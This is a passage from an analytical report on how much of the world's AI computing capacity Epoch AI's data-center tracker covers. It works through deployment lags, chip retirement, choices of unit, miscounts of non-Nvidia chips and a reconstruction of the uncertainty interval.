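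Epoch AI has said it is least confident in its Trainium estimates. But the uncertainty about Google's chips is much larger when measured in H100e, because there are many more of them.

The table ranks the designers by the gap between their low and high estimates. For Google, AMD and Huawei, these estimates are the sums of the lower and upper ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals. For Amazon and Cambricon, they come from the rougher ranges above. If the lowest outside counts for Huawei were right, its total could be as low as 0.2 million H100e, and its uncertainty would be about as large as AMD's.

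| Designer | Period | Estimate | Range | Width of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Late 2022 to November 2, 2025 | 3.1 million H100e | 2.2–4.1 million | 1.9 million |
| AMD | January 2024 to September 2025 | 1.0 million | 0.73–1.38 million | 0.65 million |
| Amazon | 2024 and 2025, without Trainium3 | 1.1 million | 0.89–1.23 million | 0.34 million |
| Huawei | 2024 and 2025 | 0.71 million | 0.58–0.86 million | 0.28 million |
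| Cambricon | 2024 and 2025 | 0.035 million | 0.035–0.047 million | 0.01 million |

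## From shipped chips to running chips

A count of shipped chips always includes some that aren't running. Some are on their way to a server maker or a data center, and others are waiting for a building or for power. Owners also keep spares and retire chips that fail or become too old. D is the shipped stock minus all these chips.

Most of the gap comes from the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale or delivery and when it starts running in a data center. Sales have grown so fast that a lag of only three months means about a fifth of all capacity ever sold is not yet running.

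### What "shipped" means for each company

The evidence behind the sales data from Epoch AI differs by company, so the lag starts at different points.

| Designer | What the estimate counts | What may remain before the chips run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and AMD | Chips for which the company has recognized revenue | Server assembly, transport, storage and installation |
| Google | TPUs that Broadcom has made | Delivery and installation |
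| Amazon | Trainium2s that have "landed" | Installation, or nothing |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of production or shipments | Depends on the analyst |
| Cambricon | Chips that the company has sold | Server assembly, transport, storage and installation |

Nvidia recognizes revenue after it delivers the hardware, often to a company that builds servers. The cloud company that will run the chips may receive them weeks later.

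A chip count can depend on whether it measures production or sales. According to Epoch AI, Cambricon made 127,673 chips in 2025, almost 9% more than it sold.

For Amazon, if "landed" chips are already running, subtracting a three-month lag would wrongly remove about three months of deliveries. In late 2025, that was roughly 325,000 Trainium2s, or 0.2 million H100e, about 1% of the world stock.

### How long the lag is

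The best public evidence on how long chips take to start running comes from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In May 2025 it disclosed that about three months passed between the delivery of its hardware and the first income from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). CoreWeave measures from delivery to its own sites, so the lag after Nvidia's sale is longer if the chips went to a server maker first. Other cloud companies may also be slower than CoreWeave.

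Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that detailed evidence on the lag between chips shipping and running is lacking. It assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of one quarter. For Meta, it estimates that 74% of the computing capacity the company owned at the end of 2025 was running, with a 90% interval of 62% to 91%. A year earlier the estimate was 68%. These percentages depend on the assumed lag, so they are not independent evidence for it.

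Even at a well-documented site, it can be unclear when chips started running. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had its first 100,000 GPUs running in September 2024 and another 100,000 by February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that between 40% and 95% of the second group was probably online at the end of 2024.

Some problems delay chips across the whole industry. In early 2025, racks of Nvidia's GB200 reportedly overheated, which held up many installations for months after cloud companies had received the hardware. By the end of March 2025, Nvidia had sold B200s totaling about 1.8 million H100e, mostly in GB200 systems. That was about a fifth of the world's shipped stock at the time, so a large part of the stock could have taken much longer than usual to start running. As of September 2026, Epoch AI knew of no comparable problem with the GB300, but it was too early to tell for Nvidia's Rubin racks.

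Power shortages can also leave chips idle. Epoch AI argues that this can't go on for long without reducing chip sales, because customers won't keep paying for hardware they can't use. Customers may still stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply. Nvidia's continued growth is therefore evidence that chips haven't been piling up unused for years, but it does little to show whether the typical lag is three months or six.

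### How fast the stock is growing

The effect of a lag depends on how much companies sell while it lasts. If the shipped stock S grows by a factor of g per year, and every chip takes L months to start running, then:

D = S / g^(L/12)

With a three-month lag between shipping and running, only 80% of the shipped stock is running at growth of 2.5 times per year, compared with the 96% that would be running at growth of 20% a year.

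Epoch AI's two growth rates, 3.3 and 2.5, both describe the capacity sold each quarter, although the headline for the first refers to global computing capacity. They differ mainly in the period they cover. Epoch AI fitted the higher rate to all sales since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The lower rate, which dates from October 2026, covers only sales since 2024. It therefore excludes 2023, when Epoch AI says quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT.

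The quarterly data show the same change. Sales rose from 0.09 million H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.53 million a year later. They then rose from about 0.9 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 4.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, which is growth of about 2.4 times per year. (The 4.2 million is the difference between the published total for 2025 and the total through September.)

A small part of the older trend comes from more companies entering the data rather than from real growth. The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, and those three companies account for about 0.2 million of the 0.9 million H100e in that year's first quarter. Epoch AI thinks the effect on the trend is minimal.

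When sales growth slows, the total stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled in 2025, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the previous year's. But by the end of 2025, the last quarter's sales made up about 21% of the stock, almost exactly the share expected if both grow 2.5 times per year. The lower rate, 2.5 times per year, is therefore better for projecting the stock through 2026. Starting from sales of 4.2 million H100e a quarter, that rate gives a shipped stock of about 38 million in early September 2026, near the low end of the range of 37 million to 45 million that the two rates span.

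A more recent figure also supports the lower rate. On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Rubin.

### The March estimate with other lags

The 26% estimate, 5.2 million H100e out of 20.2 million, builds in a three-month lag. Other lags need sales totals for other dates.

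A six-month lag means counting chips sold through September 2025, which total 16.5 million H100e in the January 2026 data. That total includes the Trainium2s that Epoch AI later removed. It falls to 16.0 million with Epoch AI's revised delivery timeline, assuming that half of the deliveries for the second half of 2025 came by September.

A lag of zero requires a sales figure for the first quarter of 2026. The table uses 5.3 million H100e, extrapolated from the previous quarter by assuming that sales grow by a factor of 2.5 per year.

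| Lag | Chips included | D | Coverage share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Sold through March 2026 (extrapolated) | 25.5 million H100e | 20% |
| Three months | Sold through December 2025 | 20.2 million | 26% |
| Six months | Sold through September 2025 | 16.0 million | 33% |

The extrapolation makes little difference to the first row. If sales had not grown at all in early 2026, the share with no lag would be 21%.

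A lag of zero isn't realistic, since nobody can install a chip on the day it is sold. Epoch AI's lag range of half a quarter to two quarters gives a coverage share of about 23% to 33%. The published 26% is closer to the low end of that range because each extra month of lag removes chips from the denominator and raises the share.

If the December estimate of 46% also assumes a three-month lag, the same range of lags would put it between 41% and 58%, assuming the stock grew by a factor of 2.5 per year and T stays the same.

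A longer lag could lower T along with D, because Epoch AI also assumes a one-quarter lag when it infers which chips a site contains. With a longer lag, those sites would have older and usually slower chips. When Epoch AI converted OpenAI's electrical capacity into H100e, uncertainty about the lag alone changed the computing power per megawatt by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16. The 33% for a six-month lag may therefore be somewhat too high, although the estimates for sites with disclosed chips wouldn't change.

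### When some chips wait much longer than others

The lag between shipping and running varies from chip to chip, so assuming a single typical lag can give a wrong estimate of how many chips are running. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running almost immediately.

Suppose the shipped stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a third of the chips start running immediately, and the rest start a year later. The chips that start immediately contribute a third of today's stock. The others contribute two thirds of the stock from a year ago, or 27% of today's, so 60% of all shipped capacity is running. Applying the typical lag of one year to every chip would give only 40%, and would overestimate the coverage share by half. Using the average lag of eight months would give 54%, which is still too low.

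The error is small when delays vary less. If half of the chips took one month and half took five, 80.5% of the stock would be running, compared with 79.5% if all took three months. So a three-month lag is a reasonable shortcut unless a large group of chips is delayed much longer, as many GB200s reportedly were in early 2025.

### Spares, failures and retirement

Chips can also drop out of use after they start running. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years but doesn't subtract retired or broken chips from its totals or make a separate deduction for spares. If 3% of the chips in D were spare or broken, the March share would rise by less than one percentage point.

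How long owners keep AI chips is disputed, and the evidence is mostly about demand. Cloud computing contracts typically last five years, according to SemiAnalysis, so many owners have customers for their chips for at least that long. GPU rental prices also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which gave owners a reason to keep old hardware running. That May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, where most of the GPUs are Hoppers that had been running for 15 to 20 months. The deal shows that customers still wanted an older generation, but not how long the chips will last.

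The age at which owners retire chips barely affects the coverage share yet. The next table shows the March estimate under strict retirement rules, where every chip starts running three months after its sale and owners switch it off at exactly the stated age. T stays at 5.2 million H100e because the tracker mostly lists sites that opened in 2024 or later.

| Service life | Chips retired by March 31, 2026 | Capacity removed | Coverage share |
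| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retirement | None | 0 | 25.7% |
| Four years | None in the data, which start in 2022 | 0 | 25.7% |
| Three years | All chips sold in 2022 | 0.3 million H100e | 26.1% |
| Two years | All chips sold in 2022 and 2023 | 1.6 million | 27.9% |

Assuming a two-year chip life, which is shorter than anything in Epoch AI's range, changes the share by only about two percentage points. Extending the lag from three months to six changes it by about seven points.

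Old chips contribute little to total computing power because newer ones are faster and far more numerous. Epoch AI found that older generations of chips tend to make up less than half of Nvidia's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. Hopper fell below half after about three years.

The same holds for the December 2026 estimate. If chips lasted three years, those sold before September 2023 would drop out. They total about 0.9 million H100e, or roughly 2% of the projected stock, so removing them would raise a coverage share of 46% to about 47%.

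Chip retirements will matter more if growth slows. When capacity has grown 2.5 times per year for a long time, chips more than three years old make up about 6% of it. At 1.5 times per year, they would make up 30%, and Epoch AI could no longer leave retirements out of D.

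## Counting in chips, computing speed or power

If the tracker had found the same fraction of every type of chip, the coverage share would be the same in any unit. But Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so it has almost certainly found a smaller fraction of old chips than of new ones. The share is therefore an average over chip types, and the unit sets the weights:

C = (n₁v₁c₁ + n₂v₂c₂ + …) / (n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + …)

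Here n₁ is the number of chips of the first type running worldwide, v₁ is how much one such chip counts in the chosen unit, and c₁ is the fraction of those chips at tracked sites. In a plain chip count, every v is 1. In H100e, v is the chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by an H100's.

### What one chip counts for

The table gives v for seven chips in four units, with the H100 set to 1. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit or 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It lists the chip's memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can read data from its memory, as 3.35 terabytes per second. The H100's rated power is 700 watts.

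| Chip | 8-bit speed | 16-bit speed | Memory bandwidth | Rated power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.39 | 2.0 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.20 | about 0.9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.87 | about 0.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 | about 1.1 |

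The other values follow from the chips' specifications, except the 910C's 8-bit speed, which is assumed to be twice its 16-bit speed. The power values for the last three chips are rough outside estimates. The B300's power value is for the version in 72-GPU racks.

Measuring speed at 16 bits instead of 8 changes almost nothing. Epoch AI explains that a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers it processes are half as long, so the ratios between chips stay the same. Google's older TPUv4 is an exception. It is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so it counts as 0.14 of an H100 in 8-bit speed and 0.28 in 16-bit speed.

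Counting in 4-bit operations would make a bigger difference. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B300 at 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second and the B200 at 9,000 trillion, although Epoch AI treats the two as equally fast at 8 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit mode. Yet Epoch AI considers a 4-bit format more likely for inference (running a finished model).

Measuring chips by memory bandwidth or power instead of 8-bit speed changes the weights of the non-Nvidia chips. With memory bandwidth, the weights of Trainium2 and the 910C each rise by about a quarter to a third, while that of Google's TPUv6e falls by almost half, from 0.93 to 0.49. With electrical power, the TPUv7 counts for less than the 910C and less than half as much as a B300, although it is nearly as fast as the B300.

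### Non-Nvidia chips by number and by speed

Non-Nvidia chips make up a larger share of the total when it is measured in chips than in computing speed or power. The next table uses the totals from the earlier sections, which cover chips through dates ranging from September to the end of 2025, depending on the company. It uses the lower of the two counts for Amazon's older chips.

| Designer | Chips | Share of chips | Share of H100e |
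| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 9.5 million | 50% | 66% |
| Google | 5.7 million | 30% | 18% |
| Amazon | 1.6 million | 8% | 6% |
| Huawei | 1.25 million | 7% | 4% |
| AMD | 0.8 million | 4% | 6% |
| Cambricon | 0.1 million | 1% | 0.2% |

Companies other than Nvidia supplied half of the chips but only a third of the computing speed. Most of the difference is due to Google, which had bought millions of small TPUs. AMD is the only one of the five companies with a larger share of H100e than of chips, because its chips are faster than an H100.

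Even so, the choice of unit may not change the coverage share much. If a tracker had found 50% of Nvidia's chips and 30% of everyone else's, regardless of model, its coverage share would be 43% measured in H100e and 40% measured in chips.

A chip count is a worse guide to growth because it doesn't reflect shifts to faster chips, such as the one in Google's TPU shipments in 2026.

### The H20

The H20 is the hardest chip to convert into H100 equivalents because its peak speed is low but its memory is faster than the H100's. It can count as a seventh of an H100 or slightly more than one, depending on the workload.

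A language model answers a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt, then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. IntuitionLabs' *GPU Inference Performance* (2026) explains that computing speed limits the first phase and memory limits the second. The chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each token, and it does little arithmetic with each parameter.

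Take a model with 70 billion parameters that each fill one byte. The chip has to read 70 gigabytes for every token it writes, and it performs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes. If nothing else slowed the chips down, these would be their best times:

| Task | H100 | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Write one token for one user | 21 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
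| Write one token for each of 100 users | 21 milliseconds | 47 milliseconds |

The H20 generates text faster than the H100 for a single user but more slowly for 100 users. With 100 users, a chip reads the parameters once for all of them but has to do 100 times as much arithmetic. Arithmetic begins to limit the H20's speed at about 37 users, and the H100's only at about 300. Real systems also have to read each user's earlier text from memory, which favors the H20.

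Chinese customers bought enough H20s for the chip to make up about 13% of Nvidia's compute sales from February 2024 to April 2025. That suggests they valued it more highly than its peak speed alone would imply, although they couldn't legally buy Nvidia's better chips.

The roughly 1.5 million H20s sold through October 2025 count as 0.2 million H100e, but they equal 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth. Counting only the H20 by memory bandwidth would add almost 1.6 million to the March 2026 denominator of 20.2 million. The coverage share would fall from 26% to 24% if none of the H20s were at tracked sites, and rise to 31% if all of them were. Some are at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, so the share would be between the two.

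### Coverage measured in power

Measuring coverage in electrical power avoids having to decide how to weight an H20 against other chips. It also removes much of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which chips are in a building.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. Its estimate for the whole world, based on chip sales, was about 30 gigawatts of facility power at the end of 2025. Dividing 15.1 by 30 gives 50%, but this compares IT power with facility power, and the two figures are 11 months apart.

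The world figure is the number of chips sold multiplied by their rated power and by 2.5, to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else in the facility. Business Today (2026) gives the unrounded total as 29.6 gigawatts, including 11.8 for the chips alone. This is the power data centers would need if all the chips ran at full load, although Business Today describes it as power they were using. Multiplying 11.8 by 1.74, Epoch AI's usual factor for converting chip power to IT power, gives about 20.5 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2025.

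The dates need adjusting too. With a three-month lag, the sites running in late November should be compared with chips sold through about the start of September. By then the shipped stock had grown from 20.2 million to about 38 million H100e, a factor of 1.88. Power grew more slowly, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's numbers for OpenAI imply an improvement of about a third a year, since the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its power capacity tripled.

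The lower ends of the world ranges below assume that the whole stock of chips became 40% more efficient each year, which is optimistic because the old chips didn't improve. The upper ends assume no improvement.

| Definition | Tracked sites, late November 2026 | World, end of 2025 | World, early September 2026 | Coverage share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IT power | 15.1 GW | 20.5 GW | 31–39 GW | 39–49% |
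| Facility power | 19.6 GW | 29.6 GW | 44–56 GW | 35–44% |

The IT row is the better comparison because its figures for the world and the tracked sites use nearly the same overhead. In the facility row, the world figure uses an overhead of 2.5, while the tracked sites' figures imply about 2.3. That difference alone lowers the share by four or five percentage points.

The world figure also dates from January 2026, before Epoch AI removed 1.1 million Trainium2s from its count. At about 500 watts each, those chips account for nearly 1 of the 20.5 gigawatts. Without them, the share measured in IT power would be 41% to 51%.

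These results fit the published 46%, but they support it less than they seem to, because the estimates of the world's AI power and its H100e use the same chip counts. If Epoch AI had assumed Nvidia prices that were too high, it would have undercounted the chips, and both shares would be too high by similar amounts. The agreement does suggest that the tracker's guesses about chip types aren't badly wrong overall, since the power of most sites doesn't depend on those guesses. But the range for efficiency is so wide that only a large mistake in them would show up.

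A world total that didn't start from shipments would be a better check, but the best-known estimates don't provide one. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes how Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory builds its US estimate from equipment shipments and how the International Energy Agency extends that method to the world. The Electric Power Research Institute starts from existing and announced construction projects instead, but covers only the United States.

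Other totals are too broad because they include data centers that have nothing to do with AI. For example, Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that all data centers together will demand 132 gigawatts of power in 2026. The tracked sites' 19.6 gigawatts would be 15% of that.

### Capacity for running agents

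Chip counts, computing speed and power don't measure how well chips work together. This matters a great deal for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, often rereading a long record of what they have already done. The largest models need many chips at once, so the connections between chips can slow them down as much as the chips themselves.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 (the rack version of the B300) has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agent work by this index, while its 8-bit speed is 2.5 times as high. Part of the gain comes from the wiring, since a B300 in a rack that links 72 GPUs has about 1.9 times the capacity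 of one in a server that links eight.

The measured growth of the world's computing capacity also depends on the index. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. The average H100e could therefore do about 77% more agent work than a year before.

So a tracker's coverage of the world's H100e can differ greatly from its coverage of agent capacity. Suppose half of the world's H100e is in GB300s and half in H100s, and a tracker has found 60% of the GB300s and 30% of the H100s. It covers 45% of the world's H100e. But the GB300s make up 91% of the world's agent capacity, so the tracker covers 57% of that capacity. If it had found 30% of the GB300s and 60% of the H100s, it would still cover 45% of the H100e but only 33% of the agent capacity.

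Epoch AI's tracker is probably closer to the first case, because it concentrates on large, recent sites. If so, the tracked sites have more than 46% of the world's capacity for running agents. How much more depends on whether their chips are in large racks or small servers, which the H100e figures don't show.

The gap between chips also depends on the test. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports measurements in which one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and one H200 ran 1.4, a factor of 41. That is larger than the index's factor of 25, even though the H200 has faster memory than the H100.

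Per megawatt, the GB300's lead shrinks to a factor of 24. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* bases such figures on the power chips draw during the test. Wccftech's numbers imply that a GB300 drew about 940 watts and an H200 about 540, well below their ratings of 1,400 and 700. A world total based on rated power therefore doesn't measure what the chips consume, and the gap between rated and actual power differs from chip to chip.

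It is less clear how non-Nvidia chips would perform. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 in an earlier test with single requests. But a TPUv7 is also much cheaper than either, so it could do less work per chip and still deliver more per dollar. Estimating how much agent work Google's fleet could do would require per-chip results on that work for each TPU model.

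## How unknown chip stocks change the coverage share

Miscounting non-Nvidia chips has a limited effect on the coverage share because they make up only about a third of the world's stock, which is the share's denominator.

### A formula for the effect

Write N for Nvidia's part of the deployed stock and U for the non-Nvidia part:

C = T / (N + U)

Suppose the true value of U differs from the estimate by a fraction e, so that e = 0.1 means 10% more chips and e = −0.1 means 10% fewer. The true coverage share is then:

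True C = estimated C / (1 + s × e), where s = U / (N + U)

Here s is the share of non-Nvidia chips in the estimated stock. When s × e is small, dividing by 1 + s × e is almost the same as multiplying by 1 − s × e. So the coverage share changes by about s times the percentage error in U, in the opposite direction. If non-Nvidia chips are 40% of the stock and there are 10% more of them than estimated, the coverage share falls by about 4% of its value, from 26% to 25%.

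The formula also works for a single designer. Google's chips are about 18% of the stock, so correcting a 10% undercount of them would lower a 26% coverage share by about half a percentage point. Huawei's chips are 3.5% of the stock, so even doubling their count would lower the share by less than one percentage point.

A percentage error in N has about twice the effect of the same percentage error in U, because Nvidia's share of the stock is about twice as large. An error in T changes the coverage share by the same percentage, so if the tracked sites have 10% more capacity than estimated, the coverage share is 10% higher.

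### The March estimate with other non-Nvidia counts

For March 31, 2026, Epoch AI divided 5.2 million H100e by 20.2 million. The table recalculates this share for different values of U. The first results column assumes that non-Nvidia chips made up 40% of the stock, the most that fits Epoch AI's statement that Nvidia has "over 60%". The second uses the more recent split for the end of 2025, which is 13.6 million H100e from Nvidia and 6.6 million from other chipmakers.

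| True value of U | Coverage share if U was estimated at 40% of the stock | Coverage share if U was estimated at 33% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 43% | 38% |
| Half the estimate | 32% | 31% |
| As estimated | 26% | 26% |
| Twice the estimate | 18% | 19% |

The 33% figure is unlikely to be far out of date. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, companies other than Nvidia supplied 34.5% of the capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

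The short version of the formula becomes inaccurate for errors this large. When U doubles in the 40% case, it gives a share of 15% instead of 18%.

U can't be zero, because the tracked capacity includes non-Nvidia chips. In the June 2026 site data, Google's sites had about 0.94 million H100e at the end of March, and Amazon's two large sites for Anthropic had 0.90 million. If those were the only non-Nvidia chips in the world, D would be 15.4 million H100e and the coverage share would be 34%. With Nvidia's 13.6 million and T fixed, that is the highest the share could be, even if the other chips have been overcounted.

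Doubling U while leaving T alone also assumes that none of the extra chips are at tracked sites. That could be wrong if, for example, Google's data centers hold faster TPUs than Epoch AI thinks, in which case T would be too low as well. If the non-Nvidia capacity at tracked sites doubled along with U, T would be 7.0 million H100e, D would be 26.8 million, and the share would still be 26%.

Halving or doubling U goes well beyond the ranges for the individual designers. The low ends of those ranges add up to 25% less than the estimate, and the high ends add up to 28% more. Errors of that size would put the March share between 24% and 28%.

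### What the Trainium2 correction would have changed

The largest known overcount in U is for Amazon's Trainium2, which Epoch AI corrected from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026. The November 2025 coverage figure predates both counts. One way to estimate how the correction would have changed that figure is to assume that its denominator of 15 million H100e already included as many Trainium2s as the January 2026 data.

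Those data imply about 2.14 million Trainium2s by November 4, 2025. The delivery timeline that Epoch AI adopted later implies about 1.20 million. The difference of 0.94 million chips equals 0.64 million H100e, so:

| | D | Coverage share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025, as published | 15.0 million H100e | 16.7% |
| With the Trainium2 correction | 14.4 million | 17.4% |
| With the Trainium2 and TPU corrections | 15.2 million | 16.5% |

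Overcounting Trainium2 chips by almost 80% changed the coverage share by less than one percentage point, because they made up only about 6% of the corrected stock.

The last row also includes Epoch AI's January 2026 upward revision for Google's TPUs, which would have added about 0.8 million H100e to the November stock. The two corrections nearly cancel, but they came from unrelated evidence and could just as well have gone in the same direction, which would have changed D by about 10%.

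A mistake about chips that have already shipped also matters less as the total stock grows. The Trainium2s that Epoch AI removed, 0.74 million H100e, equaled 3.7% of the stock in the March 2026 estimate but would be 2% of the roughly 38 million H100e sold by early September. The error from a wrong price or mix of models doesn't shrink in this way if Epoch AI keeps applying it to new sales.

### Can non-Nvidia chips explain the interval of 30% to 79%?

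D would have to be 53% larger than estimated to bring the December 2026 share down from 46% to 30%, the lower end of Epoch AI's 90% interval. If all of the error were in U, Epoch AI would have to have missed more non-Nvidia capacity than it counted. The actual non-Nvidia capacity would have to be 2.3 times the estimate if U made up 40% of the estimated stock, or 2.6 times if it made up a third.

Changing U alone cannot raise the share to the upper end, 79%. With U at zero, the share would be 77% if non-Nvidia chips had been 40% of the stock, and 69% if they had been a third. So Epoch AI must also be allowing for errors in the Nvidia count, the deployment lag or the capacity of the tracked sites.

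A few moderate errors in the same direction could raise the coverage share to 80%. This would happen if U were half the estimate, chips took six months to start running instead of three, and the tracked sites had 15% more capacity than Epoch AI estimates. None of these errors would be very surprising alone, though all three together would be somewhat unlikely.

### A reconstruction of the interval

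What follows is a reconstruction from published ranges, so its inputs may differ from those in Epoch AI's own notebook.

The published interval extends 33 percentage points above the estimate but only 16 below it. Much of this asymmetry comes from dividing one uncertain number by another. If the resulting share could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, an estimate of 46% could be as low as 31% or as high as 69%, which is 15 points down and 23 up. On a logarithmic scale, where equal factors are equal distances, the range from 31% to 69% would extend equally far on both sides of 46%.

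Even on that scale, the published interval extends slightly further above the estimate (a factor of 1.72) than below it (a factor of 1.53). Errors in U can't be the reason, because they would extend it further below. If non-Nvidia chips are a third of the stock, halving U raises the share by a factor of 1.2, but doubling U lowers it by a factor of 1.33.

Uncertainty about the deployment lag could raise the coverage share more than it could lower it. Epoch AI's range for the lag is half a quarter to two quarters. The share would be lower by a factor of 1.12 with the shortest lag and higher by a factor of 1.26 with the longest.

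To combine several sources of error, take the logarithm of the factor by which each one could raise the coverage share, and call these a₁, a₂ and so on. If the errors are independent, then approximately:

ln(upper end / 46%) = √(a₁² + a₂² + …)

The same method gives the lower end, using the factors by which each source could lower the share. The next table applies it to four sources, assuming non-Nvidia chips make up a third of the stock. The range for T assumes a correlation of 0.25 between errors at different sites, as in the earlier illustration. This gives an 80% range of ±22%, which is converted to a 90% range for the table. The lag range is also treated as a 90% range. For chips, the designers' low ends and high ends are summed separately, and each total is given as a percentage of the estimate.

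| Source of error | Assumed 90% range | Coverage share if only this is wrong | Interval if this were known exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity at tracked sites | A factor of 1.33 either way | 35–61% | 38–60% |
| Deployment lag | 1.5 to 6 months | 41–58% | 34–63% |
| Nvidia chips | 16% fewer to 18% more | 41–51% | 33–67% |
| Non-Nvidia chips | 25% fewer to 28% more | 42–50% | 33–67% |
| All four together | | 33–68% | |

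The capacity of the tracked sites is the largest source of uncertainty in the coverage share. Non-Nvidia chips are the hardest part of D to count, but they are too small a part of the fraction to dominate that uncertainty. Even if Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon all published exact chip counts, the reconstructed interval would hardly change.

A revision at a single site can noticeably change T. With a world stock of 38 million H100e, Epoch AI's November upward revision for Colossus 2 adds about one percentage point to the coverage share. A 6% cut in U would add as much.

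### Why the published interval is wider

The reconstruction comes close to the published lower end of 30%, but its upper end of 68% is well short of the published 79%. More uncertainty about non-Nvidia chips wouldn't close that gap. Even if U could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the reconstructed interval would only run from 30% to 70%.

The gap would nearly close if errors at the tracked sites were more closely correlated. With a correlation of two thirds instead of 0.25, T could be wrong by a factor of 1.53, and the interval would be 29% to 76%. That is a high correlation, but Epoch AI applies the same server overheads and similar guesses about chip types at many sites. It may also have allowed for longer lags, or for larger errors in the 2026 chip sales, which the ranges in the table don't cover.

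The way errors combine also affects the range for a single chip count. The range of 2.2 million to 4.1 million H100e for Google's TPUs through November 2, 2025 assumes that Epoch AI's estimates for every model and quarter are all too low or all too high. If the errors were independent, most would cancel out, and the range would shrink to about 2.8 million to 3.4 million.

The wide range is more realistic because the same guesses about Broadcom's profit margin and Google's share of Broadcom's revenue affect many quarters at once. The January revision changed only a few assumptions, but it raised the TPU total by 36%. If the old estimate had had the same relative range as the new one, the new estimate would have been just above the top of that range.

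### When the two halves share information

The reconstruction treats the errors in T and D as unrelated, which isn't quite true. Epoch AI infers the chip types at many sites from its data on chip ownership, but some of that ownership data is based on the sites. For example, it estimates SpaceXAI's chips from the capacity of the company's two Colossus data centers, and it uses its analysis of Amazon's sites to help estimate how many chips Amazon owns. If it then used those estimates to infer the chips at the same sites, its reasoning would be circular.

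Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only the "independent portions" of the ownership data. That should prevent a site estimate from being used to calculate itself. Whether it also keeps D separate from T depends on the company.

If the Colossus estimates for SpaceXAI are wrong, T is wrong, but N is unaffected because it comes from Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI would only have divided Nvidia's chips incorrectly between SpaceXAI and other owners.

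Amazon was different until March 2026, because Epoch AI estimated the world's total number of Trainium2s by scaling up the number at two tracked sites. At the midpoints of its ranges, each chip at those sites added about 1.7 chips to the estimated total. An overcount of 10% at the two sites at the end of 2025 would therefore have added about 0.07 million H100e to T and 0.12 million to D. In the March estimate, the error in D would have canceled a little under half of the effect on the coverage share. The total now comes from Amazon, so an overcount at those sites no longer affects D, and its effect on the coverage share is no longer partly canceled.

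#### Testing the Amazon numbers

Amazon's disclosure also makes a new check possible, since the tracked sites can't hold more Trainium2s than exist. In its June data, Epoch AI lists the two sites at a combined 0.90 million H100e on March 31, 2026. That equals 1.34 million Trainium2s, or 95% of the 1.4 million Amazon announced in early February.

This is hard to believe because Epoch AI also thinks that 15% to 30% of Anthropic's Trainium2s are elsewhere and that other users have some too. One explanation is that Amazon filled its newest halls with chips that arrived after the announcement. If deliveries had continued at the late 2025 rate of about 325,000 a quarter, the two sites would have held about 77% of the total at the end of March. Some halls could also contain the faster Trainium3, or Epoch AI could have overestimated the sites.

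If newer deliveries explain the mismatch, T included chips that the three-month lag left out of D. Adding three months' worth of Trainium2s to D would lower the March share by only about 0.25 percentage points, so the mismatch barely affects the world total. But comparing T and D company by company can reveal problems that the rule about independent data can't.

#### Shared assumptions that cancel

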